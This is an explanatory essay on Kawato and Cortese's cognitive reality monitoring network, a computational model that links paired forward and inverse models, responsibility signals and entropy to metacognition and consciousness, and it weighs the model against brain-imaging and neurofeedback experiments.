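# The cognitive reality monitoring network: Kawato and Cortese's model of metacognition and consciousness

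## Internal models and the problem of learning from few trials

The cognitive reality monitoring network (CRMN) is a computational model of how the human brain monitors its own activity. Mitsuo Kawato and Aurelio Cortese, computational neuroscientists at the ATR research institute in Kyoto, proposed it in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) and developed it in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness* (2024). In the model, many small simulations of the body and the world run elsewhere in the brain and send their errors to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. The prefrontal cortex uses these errors to score how well each simulation suits the present situation. The model holds that each score underlies a person's confidence in one mental process, and that the spread of all the scores determines whether the person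 is conscious of anything.

The parts of the CRMN come mostly from research on movement and learning. Cortese and Kawato present consciousness as a result of how such a system selects among its parts. This explanation therefore starts with arm movement.

### Forward and inverse models

An internal model is a neural circuit that simulates some part of the body or the outside world. A person reaching for a cup could use two of them. An inverse model computes the motor command that would produce the desired hand movement. A forward model works in the same direction as the arm, from command to movement. It receives a copy of the command and predicts where the hand will go.

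In a hypothetical simple arm, a command of size *u* moves the hand 3*u* centimetres. To reach a cup 30 centimetres away, the inverse model computes a command of 30 ÷ 3 = 10. The forward model receives this command and predicts a movement of 3 × 10 = 30 centimetres. When both models are accurate, the chain returns its original input, so it is an identity function. Much of the CRMN relies on this property. If the output differs from the input, at least one model is inaccurate or the pair does not suit the task.

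In papers from 1987 and 1992, Kawato and colleagues placed both kinds of model in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with inverse models in its lateral part and forward models in its medial part. It was harder to explain how the cerebellum could learn them. Sensory feedback about where the hand went can correct a forward model, but an inverse model has no equivalent source of correction because no part of the brain holds the ideal command in advance. Kawato's solution, feedback-error learning, uses the corrections that a moving arm needs anyway. If the hand drifts left, a feedback loop issues a command that pushes it right. Because that correction is itself a motor command, it shows roughly how the original command should have differed. The corrections shrink as the inverse model improves.

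In support of this, Kawato and Cortese cite proofs that the learning converges, robots that learned in this way, recordings from cells in the cerebellum of monkeys whose eyes were following a moving scene, and brain scans of people learning to use a new tool. Most of this evidence concerns inverse models and all of it concerns movement, so it doesn't settle whether the cortex uses the same mechanism for seeing or thinking.

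Kawato, Hayakawa and Inui extended the idea to vision in 1993. Light, surfaces and shapes produce an image on the retina, and the brain has to work backwards from the image to its causes. In their proposal, connections running up the visual hierarchy, from early visual areas to more abstract ones, carry an inference model, which estimates those causes from the raw image, for example a white cup lit from the left. Connections running back down carry a generative model, which reconstructs the image such a cup would produce. The inference model makes a fast, approximate estimate in a single pass, and repeated exchanges between the two models then refine it. This arrangement was meant to explain how people see so quickly, even though problems of this kind usually take many rounds of computation.

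In vision, the generative (forward) model runs downward, from abstract description to raw detail, whereas in movement the inverse model runs downward, from goal to muscles. The CRMN has pairs of forward and inverse models for both the senses and movement. Each module is one such pair, for one sense or type of movement at one level of abstraction.

### Thirty years or a few hundred trials

As a rough guide, a learning system needs about as many training samples as it has adjustable parts. Kawato and Cortese apply this rule to the cerebellum, where a single microzone, a small functional unit, has at least a billion modifiable synapses, the connections between neurons. At one sample a second, collecting a billion samples would take more than 30 years. The whole human brain has about 10^14 synapses, for which the same calculation gives about three million years. Yet animals learn new movements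 and tasks within a few hundred trials, and may avoid a toxic food after eating it once.

The rough guide comes from a classical formula. The expected error on new cases is about *d*/(2*n*), where *d* is the number of free parameters and *n* is the number of training samples. To reduce the error to 0.05, a learner needs ten samples for every parameter, so 300 trials are enough for 30 parameters.

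These figures are rough estimates. The formula holds only when *n* is large, and Kawato and Cortese acknowledge that newer estimates, developed after the success of deep learning, require far fewer samples. Genes also account for some abilities. A foal stands right after birth, and it is hard to tell how much of a person's skill with a new tool was there beforehand. Avoiding a food after one bad meal is also a far simpler problem than learning how an arm behaves. But even if the 30-year estimate were cut substantially, it would still amount to far more than a few hundred trials.

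The proposed solution is to make the learning problem smaller. One method is to divide it among modules, so that one learns to lift full cups and another to lift empty ones, and neither has to cover every object. A hierarchy divides the problem further, with an upper level that handles a few coarse states and actions ("hand at the cup", "grasp") and a lower level that works out the finger movements within one small region of the task. The brain can also discard dimensions. An image of a table contains thousands of details, but the cup's position and weight may be nearly all that matters for picking it up, and a learner that keeps only those has far fewer parameters to set.

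This helps only if something picks the right module and the right details. A bad choice wastes a few hundred trials on learning the wrong thing, and a slow one uses up the trials that the division was supposed to save. Most of the new ideas in the CRMN concern how to make that choice.

### How earlier models chose a module

The first precursor is the mixture of experts, which Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 1991. Several small networks, the experts, work on the same problem, and another network, the gate, sets how much weight each one gets. Cortese (2021) explains in *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning* that in such architectures, the system's action is a weighted average or product of the experts' proposals, and the weights usually come from their prediction errors. In the 1991 version, the expert that learns the task best gets the most weight. To find that expert,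 the system has to compare each expert's output with the correct answer, which a teacher must supply.

MOSAIC, which Kawato developed with Daniel Wolpert and Masahiko Haruno between 1998 and 2001, gave every module a forward and an inverse model and did not need to be given the correct answer. When a person lifts a cup without knowing whether it is full, the "full" module predicts a slow rise and the "empty" module a quick one. The module whose forward model better predicts the sensory feedback takes control, and its inverse model supplies the commands. A reinforcement-learning version by Kenji Doya and colleagues followed in 2002. Its modules learned from reward but were still selected by the accuracy of their forward models.

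Kawato and Cortese argue that neither criterion would work in a brain with many levels. A module deep in the hierarchy works with abstractions and has neither the correct answer nor the raw state of the world to compare them with, but it can compare its own two models with each other. The CRMN therefore selects modules by how closely the two models in each pair agree, a comparison that is possible at every level. It also uses the reward prediction error, the difference between expected and received reward, which none of the earlier models used for selection.

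Agreement within a pair also had a precedent in Kawato's 1997 book chapter *Bidirectional theory approach to consciousness*, which connected paired models with conscious experience. Kawato and Cortese describe its theory as a coherence model whose essential elements are pairs of forward and inverse models. The link to consciousness therefore predates the CRMN by more than twenty years, although the mechanism for choosing modules came from motor control.

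Under the new criterion, a pair of models can agree with each other and still be wrong about the world. Suppose the simple arm tires, so that a command of size *u* now moves the hand only 2*u* centimetres, while both models still assume 3*u*. For a reach of 30 centimetres, the inverse model computes a command of 10 and the forward model predicts a movement of 30, so the two agree, but the hand stops at 20. MOSAIC would detect the error because it compares the prediction with sensory feedback. A system that checks only agreement would miss it. The CRMN is partly protected, since its forward models also receive estimates from lower levels and a missed cup should show up as a missing reward.

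### Confidence, reality and experience

Being conscious of a cup involves more than choosing a module, and the CRMN connects the two using terms that people tend to conflate in everyday speech.

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own mental processes. Experimenters mostly measure it through confidence. For example, a person decides which way some dots are moving, then rates how sure they are. Good metacognition means that high ratings go with correct answers. Someone can be poor at the task and still have good metacognition if they know when they are guessing. Confidence can also be measured without speech. Cortese describes tasks in which monkeys can decline a risky choice for a safe one, and others in which the time a rodent will wait for a reward is used as a measure of its confidence.

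Reality monitoring means distinguishing brain activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain produced itself. Psychologists first studied it in memory, where the question is whether a person saw something or only imagined it. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Jon Simons suggests that failures of reality monitoring may explain unconscious plagiarism, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one. The same problem arises in perception, where it can have more than one layer. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming point out in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* that a lucid dream feels real even though the dreamer knows it is not.

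Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A system has it when there is "something it is like" to be that system, a phrase Cortese and Kawato take from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A lucid dreamer has plenty of subjective experience while correctly judging that the scene is unreal. Any theory that explains experience through reality monitoring must therefore specify which layer of monitoring is involved.

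### Who trains the discriminator?

In 2019 two researchers independently proposed such a theory, both modeling it on the generative adversarial network (GAN) from machine learning. A GAN consists of two competing neural networks. The generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of cats. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial pictures and estimates which are real. Training rewards the discriminator for correct judgments and the generator for pictures that pass as real, so competition improves both networks.

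Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, started from the fact that the brain reuses its neurons. In *The consciousness battle*, an essay on Big Think, Lau explains that the cells that fire when a person sees a cat also fire when the person imagines or remembers one, and sometimes at random. Their firing alone therefore does not show its cause. Lau argued that the brain needs something like a discriminator to tell these cases apart, and that a person consciously sees the cat when the discriminator classifies the signal as a true representation of the world at that moment. This would also explain why an experience can persist when the person knows it is wrong. The audience at a magic show knows that the magician has not vanished, but still sees the magician vanish.

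The psychologist Samuel Gershman reached a similar view in *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019) by considering how people see wallpaper. A person in a papered room seems to see the pattern in sharp detail even at the edge of vision, where the eye resolves very little. They may be just as certain that the pattern continues behind their head, yet they have no impression of seeing it there. So the vividness of an experience cannot simply be the strength of a belief. Gershman suggests that people experience as real whatever the discriminator classifies as real, and that the brain's simulations of the edge of vision are good enough to be classified that way. In this scheme, the sensory pathways at the back of the brain act as the generator. The discriminator is in the front of the prefrontal cortex, a region active when people judge whether they saw or imagined an object. Gershman calls the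 paper's discussion of psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative".

The mathematics of the proposal shows where the difficulty lies. Let *x* be sensory data, *z* the hidden cause behind it, and *D*(*x*, *z*) the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the pair is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise the sum of two averages, and the generator to minimise the same sum:

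average of log *D*(*x*, *z*) over real data with inferred causes + average of log(1 − *D*(*x*, *z*)) over simulated data with the causes that produced them.

Computing this requires sorting every pair into the first average or the second. That is easy in a computer, because the programmer knows which pictures came from the camera, but in a brain, sorting signals into real and self-made is what the discriminator is supposed to learn. Kawato and Cortese object that a brain with such labels would practically need a homunculus, a little person inside the head who already knows which activity represents the outside world. Gershman also leaves open which biologically plausible learning rule could carry out the training.

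The objection may be a little too strong. When a person deliberately pictures a cat, the brain's own instruction could leave a trace that labels the image as imagined. *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, Michel's chapter on Lau's theory, lists voluntary control among the cues a discriminator could use, along with a signal's predictability and its strength relative to background noise. But control is an imperfect cue, because people also change what they really see by moving their eyes at will. Random firing is harder to identify, because no instruction precedes it and, by Michel's account, it can be as strong as the response to a real face.

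In their 2021 paper, Kawato and Cortese keep the idea of a prefrontal monitor but remove the need for labels. The brain can compute the mismatch within each pair of models, and the error in its reward predictions, without being told what is real. The CRMN learns from these errors, and it replaces the discriminator's output with the entropy of the resulting scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

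## How the network computes confidence and consciousness

The CRMN repeats one calculation in every module and then combines the results in the prefrontal cortex. Kawato and Cortese describe this process in a series of short equations. The example of a person looking at a white cup in a quiet kitchen can illustrate them.

### The error of a single module

A visual module holds two estimates of the same thing, for example the size of the cup. The inference model produces *x*, and the generative model produces *x̂*. The mismatch is the distance between them, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖. If *x* is a width of 8 centimetres and a height of 10, and *x̂* is a width of 8 and a height of 9, the mismatch is 1.

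In a motor module, the two quantities are the state the person wants and the state the forward model predicts. The command at one motor level serves as the desired state for the level below. A decision to grasp the cup becomes a target position for the hand, which becomes a target for the muscles.

Kawato and Cortese place these comparisons in the layered circuits of the cortex. Each area uses its mismatch to refine its estimates and also sends the mismatch to the prefrontal cortex. Cortese and Kawato add that direct pathways from sensory areas could speed this up.

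Kawato and Cortese expect irrelevant modules to show large mismatches, such as the visual modules of an animal that has to tell prey from predators by smell in total darkness. The equation does not guarantee this, because a visual module that predicts blackness and receives blackness has no mismatch.

The second part of the error helps with such cases. Each module also predicts reward from its own representation of the world, through loops that connect it with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures involved in learning from reward. The symbol δ stands for the module's reward prediction error. A module that represents only blackness cannot predict whether the approaching animal will be a meal, so its δ stays large. A brain with 10,000 representations would compute 10,000 such errors in parallel.

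The cognitive prediction error, *e*, combines the two parts:

*e*² = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *w*δ²

The weight *w* sets how much the reward prediction error δ counts. If the mismatch and δ are both 1 and *w* is 2, *e*² is 1 + 2 = 3. Squaring removes the sign of δ, so an unexpected reward raises a module's error as much as the absence of an equally large expected one.

### Scoring the modules against each other

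The prefrontal cortex then converts the errors into likelihoods with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The likelihood *L* of a module is

*L* = exp(−*e*²/σ²) ÷ (the sum of exp(−*e*²/σ²) over all modules)

Suppose the brain had only four modules, for sight, hearing, touch and smell, and that σ² = 1. As the person looks at the cup, the error *e*² is 0 for the visual module and 3 for each of the others. The exponentials are 1 for sight and about 0.05 for each of the others, for a total of 1.15. Dividing by this total gives sight a likelihood of 0.87 and the others about 0.04 each.

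The constant σ² sets how sharply the modules compete. If it were 10, the same errors would give sight only 0.31. Kawato and Cortese do not specify σ² or *w*, but experience with MOSAIC, the earlier motor model, suggests that the choice of σ² matters. In *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001) call the equivalent constant critical for successful learning. They had to tune it by hand in the original version, so they introduced an algorithm that estimates it from the data.

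Likelihoods are available only after the modules have made errors. At high levels of the hierarchy, the CRMN therefore adds a prior, λ̂, which predicts how suitable each module will be. The network learns to compute this prior from the most abstract representations, without using error signals. MOSAIC had a similar component. For example, a person about to lift a box that looks heavy prepares a strong pull before touching it, and corrects the pull if the box turns out to be light. In simulations by Haruno and colleagues, an arm learned to associate the shapes of objects with how they moved. When an object with a familiar shape moved in an unexpected way, the wrong modules became active first, and feedback then corrected the choice.

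The responsibility signal, λ, is the module's final score. At low and intermediate levels it equals the likelihood. At high levels it is the product of prior and likelihood:

λ = λ̂ × *L*

The resulting λ also trains the prior, so that the forecast moves towards the outcome.

The prefrontal cortex sends λ back to the rest of the cortex, where it controls how much each module contributes to perception, action and learning. Kawato and Cortese describe these roles in words. *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) gave equations for them in an earlier model. In that model, λ multiplies each module's prediction, its proposed action and the errors from which it learns. With the scores from the kitchen, the visual module would supply 87 percent of the action and receive 87 percent of the correction. The other modules would change little, so they would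 keep what they had learned in situations that suited them better.

### One score per module, one entropy for the whole brain

In the CRMN, metacognition depends on the λ of individual modules. A person can have different levels of confidence about the cup's colour and its movement because a different module supplies each score. Cortese and Kawato therefore describe metacognition as a vector, a list of numbers that exist at the same time.

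Consciousness depends on a single number, the entropy *S* of all the responsibility signals:

*S* = −Σ λ ln λ

*S* is the sum of each λ multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. In the kitchen example, the visual module contributes 0.12 and the others about 0.14 each, so *S* is about 0.53. If all four modules had the same error, each λ would be 0.25 and *S* would be ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible value for four shares that add up to 1. In the model, a person is conscious of what the high-scoring modules represent when *S* is low, and of nothing when *S* is high. Neither of the two main papers sets a threshold.

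This division allows metacognition without consciousness. For example, with errors of 2, 3, 3 and 3, the best module has a λ of 0.48, well above the others at 0.17, but *S* is 1.27, close to the maximum. Kawato and Cortese interpret the 2020 experiment that inspired the model this way, because people's confidence in it carried information about a brain state they were not aware of.

*S* cannot specify what a person is conscious of. If the person were listening to a phone and ignoring the cup, so that hearing had the error of 0 and sight had 3, *S* would still be 0.53. Cortese and Kawato call the single construct from the entropy calculation "the content of consciousness", but also describe that content as a weighted sum of the few modules with large λ. Only the weighted sum can distinguish a cup from a phone, because entropy can at most determine whether there is an experience, and perhaps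 how strong it is.

### Learning without labels

The CRMN uses errors in place of the labels that Gershman's proposed discriminator would need. The mismatches and reward errors determine λ, which trains the prior. The prior then serves as the discriminator, making quick judgments from abstract information. Kawato and Cortese equate a low *S* with a discriminator classifying its input as real, and a high *S* with classifying it as artificial.

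Kawato and Cortese give the example of a person who intends to move a finger to the right while watching a video of a finger moving to the left. The signals coming down from the motor areas represent a rightward movement whatever is on the screen, so they are not enough to determine what is real. Comparing them with the signals coming up from the eyes reveals the conflict, and this requires only a subtraction. They argue that this also removes the need for a homunculus, because the prefrontal cortex receives only coarse summaries and error signals and applies a fixed calculation to them.

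The same comparison is supposed to distinguish a seen cat from an imagined one. During imagination, signals run down from the prefrontal cortex but no matching signals arrive from the eyes, so the mismatch is large, especially at low levels. Kawato and Cortese make an exception for vivid imagery, suggesting that loops between the two models at intermediate levels can generate upward signals that agree with the downward ones, which would make the imagined cat conscious. But the mismatch would then be small even though the brain made the cat up, so it could help explain why the person experiences the cat but not how they know it is imaginary.

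Labels may also be easier to obtain than the homunculus objection assumes. Benjamin and Kording (2023), in *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators*, propose that the brain could get them from its cycle of waking and sleeping. In their scheme, the discriminators are interneurons, cells that connect only with their neighbours. When an interneuron and its inputs are active together, their connections strengthen if the animal is awake and weaken if it is dreaming, so the cell learns to respond to activity that the senses evoke. In simulations this worked well for networks with many internal loops but poorly for large ones, although alternating faster between evoked and generated activity partly corrected the problem. No one has shown that real interneurons learn this way. Still, the proposal weakens the claim that a discriminator needs a homunculus to train it, so supporters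 of the CRMN need other arguments for it.

### Testing the equations on small cases

The formulas are simple enough to test by hand, and the problems below follow from them. The table shows some cases with four modules and σ² = 1, without the prior.

| Errors *e*² | Responsibility signals λ | Entropy *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 3, 3 | 0.87, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 10, 13, 13, 13 | 0.87, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.53 |
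| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |

In the second row every module fits badly, yet *S* is the same as in the first. Adding 10 to every error multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels out. *S* therefore measures how much better the best module fits than the others, not how well it matches the world. This conflicts with Kawato and Cortese's interpretation that high entropy means all modules are inappropriate, since all modules can be inappropriate while entropy is low.

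In Kawato and Cortese's model, minimising *S* helps drive learning, alongside reward. *S* falls when the best module improves, but it also falls when the others get worse. For example, errors of 0, 6, 6 and 6 bring *S* down to 0.05 even though the best module has not improved.

Fixing this problem would require a measure of absolute fit, which related models have. *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* proposes that the prefrontal cortex estimates the probability that the current situation matches any of its stored strategies, and starts exploring when that probability is low. The COIN model of motor learning, which *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* applies to movement experiments, can infer that a person has entered a context they have never encountered.

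The CRMN could imitate this with a fifth option, "none of the above", that has a fixed error of 3. For modules with errors of 10, 13, 13 and 13, the new option would take more than 99 percent of the responsibility, so *S* would drop to about 0.01. The rule for consciousness would then have to change so that a low *S* indicates consciousness only when a real module has the most responsibility.

Cortese and Kawato do not make this repair in 2024. They repeat that a large mismatch leads to high entropy and no conscious access, and add that the brain may then direct resources to the module concerned and quickly reduce its error. That may explain how a surprising event becomes conscious, but it does not help with the second row, where entropy is already low.

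When the sight and hearing modules both fit perfectly, *S* rises from 0.53 to 0.88. Someone who sees a cup clearly while a phone rings would therefore be closer to unconsciousness than someone who only sees the cup. When all four modules fit perfectly, *S* reaches its maximum, as it does when all four fail equally. This is awkward for the theory because Kawato and Cortese also require agreement along the whole hierarchy for consciousness, from raw detail to abstract description. If each level is a module, that agreement raises the entropy, which should be low for consciousness.

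The effect is milder in a large brain. With 10,000 modules the maximum of *S* is about 9.2, and two modules with no error and negligible competition give only 0.69. But if one module had no error and the other 9,999 had an error of 3, the best module would receive only 0.2 percent of the responsibility. For it to receive 87 percent, the others' error would have to be about 11. *S* would then be 1.58, which is higher than when four modules share responsibility equally. Any threshold of *S* for consciousness would therefore have to depend on the number of modules.

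One solution would be to count compatible modules as a group. Pooling the scores for sight and hearing in the third row would give shares of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.02, and lower *S* to 0.22. Cortese and Kawato suggest something similar when they write that low entropy can reflect "a minimal set of modules" with high responsibility. But they do not change the formula, and the model has no rule for deciding which modules belong together. They also defend the idea of a single content by citing binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and people mostly see the two in alternation. But those pictures compete for the same place in the visual field, unlike a cup and a ringtone.

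At high levels, the model multiplies each module's likelihood by its prior but does not divide by the sum of these products, so the responsibility signals (λ) need not add up to 1. As a result, the entropy (*S*) can be low even when no module is favored. For example, if four high-level modules have equal errors, each has a likelihood of 0.25. If each also has a prior of 0.04, every λ is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 and *S* is about 0.18, well below the 0.53 for the case with a clear winner.

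Training makes this worse. Because λ is the prior times a number below 1, a prior that is updated toward λ keeps shrinking. If the four priors start at 0.25 and are set equal to λ after every round, *S* goes from 0.69 to 0.26 to 0.09 in three rounds. Under the entropy rule, the person would become conscious because the priors had shrunk.

This problem is the easiest to fix. Haruno et al. and Doya et al. both divide the product of prior and likelihood by the sum of all such products, as Bayes' rule requires. This returns the four undecided modules to 0.25 each and *S* to 1.39. Kawato co-wrote both papers, so the 2021 equation may simply omit the division for brevity. In 2024, Cortese and Kawato call the prior a "scaling factor" and do not restore the division.

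**Confidence in many things at once.** Restoring the division makes the scores add up to 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5, and ten equally good modules get 0.1 each. This makes it harder to explain how a person can be sure, all at once, that the cup is white, the phone is ringing and the floor is cold. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, concluded from behavioural experiments and modelling that the frontal lobes can monitor three or four strategies at the same time. Under a shared softmax, the scores of four strategies that all worked well could average no more than 0.25.

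A shared softmax also makes one module's confidence depend on another's errors. In the table, sight has a λ of 0.87 when hearing fits badly and 0.48 when hearing fits well, although sight's own error is 0 both times. Confidence about the cup would therefore vary with how well hearing fits the phone, making it a poorer guide to whether the person had seen the cup correctly.

Cortese and Kawato suggest the opposite, that people should judge their confidence in several decisions, for example about different features of a stimulus, as quickly and efficiently as their confidence in one. This prediction would make sense if each domain had its own softmax, so that modules for colour competed only with other modules for colour. Their 2024 account seems closer to this, with separate confidence signals for colour, motion and memory and a general signal above them, but it still defines λ as a softmax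 without specifying which modules are included in the sum. If each domain had its own sum, the scores across the whole brain would add up to the number of domains, and *S* would need a new definition.

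## What brain experiments show

The CRMN grew out of an experiment on whether people can learn from a pattern of their own brain activity without knowing about it.

### Learning from a hidden brain state

Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, had 18 people choose between two gambles, A and B, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured their neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen. About a week earlier, the researchers had scanned the same people as they watched dots drift left or right. They used those scans to build a decoder for each person, a program that classifies brain activity as more like "left" or more like "right". The decoders used activity in the visual cortex for nine people, with about 70 percent accuracy, and in the prefrontal cortex for the other nine, with about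 66 percent accuracy.

Each trial of the gambling task began with a blank screen. The decoder classified the person's brain activity during this period as "left" or "right", and its output determined which gamble was better. After "left", A had an 80 percent chance of paying 30 yen and B had a 20 percent chance. After "right", the odds switched. The person then watched dots move at random for eight seconds, guessed their direction, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and chose A or B. Nothing on the screen indicated which gamble was better, and nobody told the participants that their brain activity mattered.

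People chose the better gamble on about 52 percent of trials in the first session, which was not reliably above chance, and on about 54 percent in the second, which was. In the third session, the dots increasingly moved in the direction the decoder had picked, the rate rose to 71 percent, and 16 of the 18 people worked out the rule. The evidence for unconscious learning therefore comes mainly from the second session, though the improvement over the first was not statistically significant. With these odds, choosing the better gamble 54 percent of the time wins about 52 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 80 percent for someone who knows the rule.

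Still, the small advantage does not seem to come from a simple habit of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. That habit would have produced the first session's results but not the second's. In the second session, a learning model that kept imperfect track of the hidden state fitted 14 of the 18 people better than one that ignored it.

Kawato and Cortese conclude that people can learn "gigantic problems" from small samples. This is a broad claim to base on a difference of four percentage points. The brain has an enormous number of possible activity patterns, but the decoder sorted them into only two classes, using a distinction between left and right that the brain already makes. Cortese and colleagues reply that the problem was still complex for the participants' brains, which had no information about which region or moment mattered.

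Participants' learning was also related to their confidence. People whose confidence had tracked their accuracy well a week earlier tended to gamble better in the first two sessions (a correlation of 0.56). From the second session on, people made better choices and had smaller reward prediction errors when they were more confident. The researchers also decoded confidence from the prefrontal cortex and the size of the reward prediction error from the basal ganglia. High confidence went with small errors more consistently in each successive session. However, the error decoder was only 57 percent accurate, and the researchers had trained it on the third session, which may have inflated the link in that session.

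These results are correlational, and Cortese and colleagues acknowledge that confidence might simply reflect a successful search for the hidden state. The timing also complicates the CRMN's account. People rated their confidence before they learned whether they had won, so that trial's reward prediction error cannot have produced the rating. The error would have to come from earlier trials, but in the first two sessions people were no more confident after a win than after a loss. The size of the error had only a mild, noisy relationship with confidence on the next trial.

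Kawato and Cortese find further support in the brain areas whose activity followed reward prediction errors. They say these areas covered the whole brain on the first day and shrank quickly over the next two, as would happen if the prefrontal cortex were narrowing down which modules to rely on. But the original paper reports that activity was widespread in both of the first two sessions and narrowed only in the third, when the dots revealed the answer. Cortese and colleagues note that this change in the task could explain the difference.

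The link between confidence and reward prediction errors motivated the CRMN's account of metacognition and consciousness, so the model's agreement with this experiment is not an independent test of the model.

### Changing confidence directly

Decoded neurofeedback (DecNef) comes closer to testing cause and effect. Participants see a disc that grows when their brain activity resembles a target pattern. They earn money for making it grow, but nobody tells them what the pattern represents. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) trained ten people this way in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*. Each person spent two days producing patterns associated with high confidence and two days producing those associated with low confidence, with at least a week between the two pairs of days.

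Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of the 20 cases, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that high-confidence training initially raised ratings by 0.37 on a four-point scale and low-confidence training had an effect about a third as large. How accurately people judged the dots did not change.

The result supports the idea that the brain computes confidence separately from the perceptual decision. It fits the CRMN less well, because the responsibility signal λ that underlies confidence in a module also controls how much the module contributes to perception. Raising λ for motion might therefore change how well people see motion if other modules were competing with the motion module. The training was also not specific to the prefrontal cortex. Seven people were best at producing the pattern in a parietal region, towards the back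 of the head, and three in prefrontal regions, with similar effects on confidence.

The ATR group has calculated responsibility signals for one learning task. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), 33 people learned which fruit a cartoon character preferred. The characters varied in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation, but only two of these features mattered at a time. A learner could memorise all eight combinations, or ignore the irrelevant feature and learn only four. The researchers modelled the learning with four experts, one that tracked all three features and three that each tracked a different pair. They calculated each expert's responsibility signal from its reward prediction errors alone, whereas the CRMN also uses the mismatch between paired models.

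The expert with the right pair of features received the highest score, as expected. But models with a single strategy often explained people's choices more simply, and the researchers concede that the mixture of experts "does not provide a solid account of the data". People who ignored the irrelevant feature more often were also more confident, but participants rated their confidence only once, at the end of the session, so the ratings cannot show whether confidence followed λ from trial to trial.

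In a follow-up with 22 of these people, the researchers used neurofeedback to reward a pattern of visual brain activity that represented one feature. Afterwards, the simpler four-combination strategy best described 123 of 176 blocks of trials in which that feature mattered, and 90 of 176 in which it did not. Reward can therefore influence which features people use to learn. The CRMN predicts this, but many other models of learning would too.

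Only one of the group's neurofeedback experiments asked people during training what they saw. In *Multivoxel patterns for perceptual confidence are associated with false color detection*, Knotts, Cortese and colleagues (2019) rewarded 15 people for producing two patterns of brain activity at once, one for red in the visual cortex and one for high confidence in frontal and parietal regions. Meanwhile, the participants looked at stripes that were colourless on more than 97 percent of trials and regularly reported whether they saw any colour. False reports of colour were associated with the high-confidence pattern.

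This would be expected if confidence and conscious perception share a mechanism, but the participants may also have become more willing to say "yes" without seeing any colour. *Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception* (2025) reports that a brain signal of confidence that a pattern was present appeared 250 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, and was similar whether people saw a real pattern or falsely saw one in visual noise. Both studies link confidence to false perception, but neither measured the mismatches or the entropy that the CRMN uses to explain it.

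### Why people do not notice the induced patterns

Neurofeedback can produce strong brain patterns that change people's behaviour even though they don't know what the patterns represent. In the 2016 experiment, participants could only guess whether they had trained for high or low confidence first. Five guessed correctly and four incorrectly.

Kawato and Cortese attribute this to the pattern's isolation. When a person produces a pattern for red in the visual cortex while looking at something grey, the eyes send no signal for red and higher areas send down no prediction of it. The mismatch between the generative and inference models is therefore large, and λ is small. In the model, a strong pattern in one area does not produce awareness without support from the levels above and below.

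λ also controls learning and action, so a module with a small λ should learn little and have little influence on behaviour. Yet the induced patterns do change behaviour, with effects that Kawato and Cortese describe as medium to large. The rewards add to the problem, because as a person learns to expect payment for the pattern, the module's reward prediction error should shrink, which would raise λ and bring the pattern closer to awareness. λ could stay small if the mismatch outweighed the reward error, but that would still leave unexplained how a module with a small λ learns.

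### Blindsight, aphantasia, agency and rivalry

Kawato and Cortese apply the same reasoning to several conditions. The facts were already known in every case, so these explanations mainly test whether the model is consistent.

People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report no experience of certain objects, but can tell them apart when forced to guess. Kawato and Cortese propose that the signals coming up from the eyes are too weak to form an abstract description, so no prediction comes back down and the mismatch is large. But their formula suggests that the mismatch can be smaller than in a sighted person. If the upward signal has a strength of 1 and the downward signal is 0, the mismatch is 1. A sighted person with signals of 10 and 8 would have a mismatch of 2, and so a worse score. The explanation would work better if the model measured mismatch relative to signal strength.

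People with aphantasia can do tasks that call for mental imagery but report no images. The proposed cause is either weak loops between the generative and inference models or a fault in the monitoring network. These causes should have different effects, because a fault in the network would probably also disturb ordinary vision and confidence.

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own movements. When a person watches a video of a moving arm, the mismatch in the visual modules is small, so the person sees the arm. The motor areas also respond to the video, but they receive no intention to move from higher areas, so the mismatch there is large and the person does not experience the movement as their own. This is the most natural of the explanations because the CRMN's forward models came from motor control, where they already compare commands with their results. The explanation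 becomes less informative when Kawato and Cortese extend it to psychosis, in which the sense of agency can break down. They suggest that the fault could be in the monitoring network, the mismatch calculation, the forward models or the inverse models, so few results could count against the account.

In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture and the viewer's perception alternates between the two. Kawato and Cortese left this to future work in 2021, and their equations do not explain the alternation. Both pictures stay in view and both could fit equally well, which would give their modules equal responsibility. Something else would have to make perception switch, such as a module's response weakening after it has been dominant for a while.

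### Imagining without believing

Mental imagery is the hardest case for the model. Many people can easily picture a cat they know is not there. The local loops that Kawato and Cortese propose could explain the experience, but not how people know the cat is imaginary. Kawato and Cortese predict that the efficiency of these loops, and their level in the hierarchy, determine how strongly a person experiences an image.

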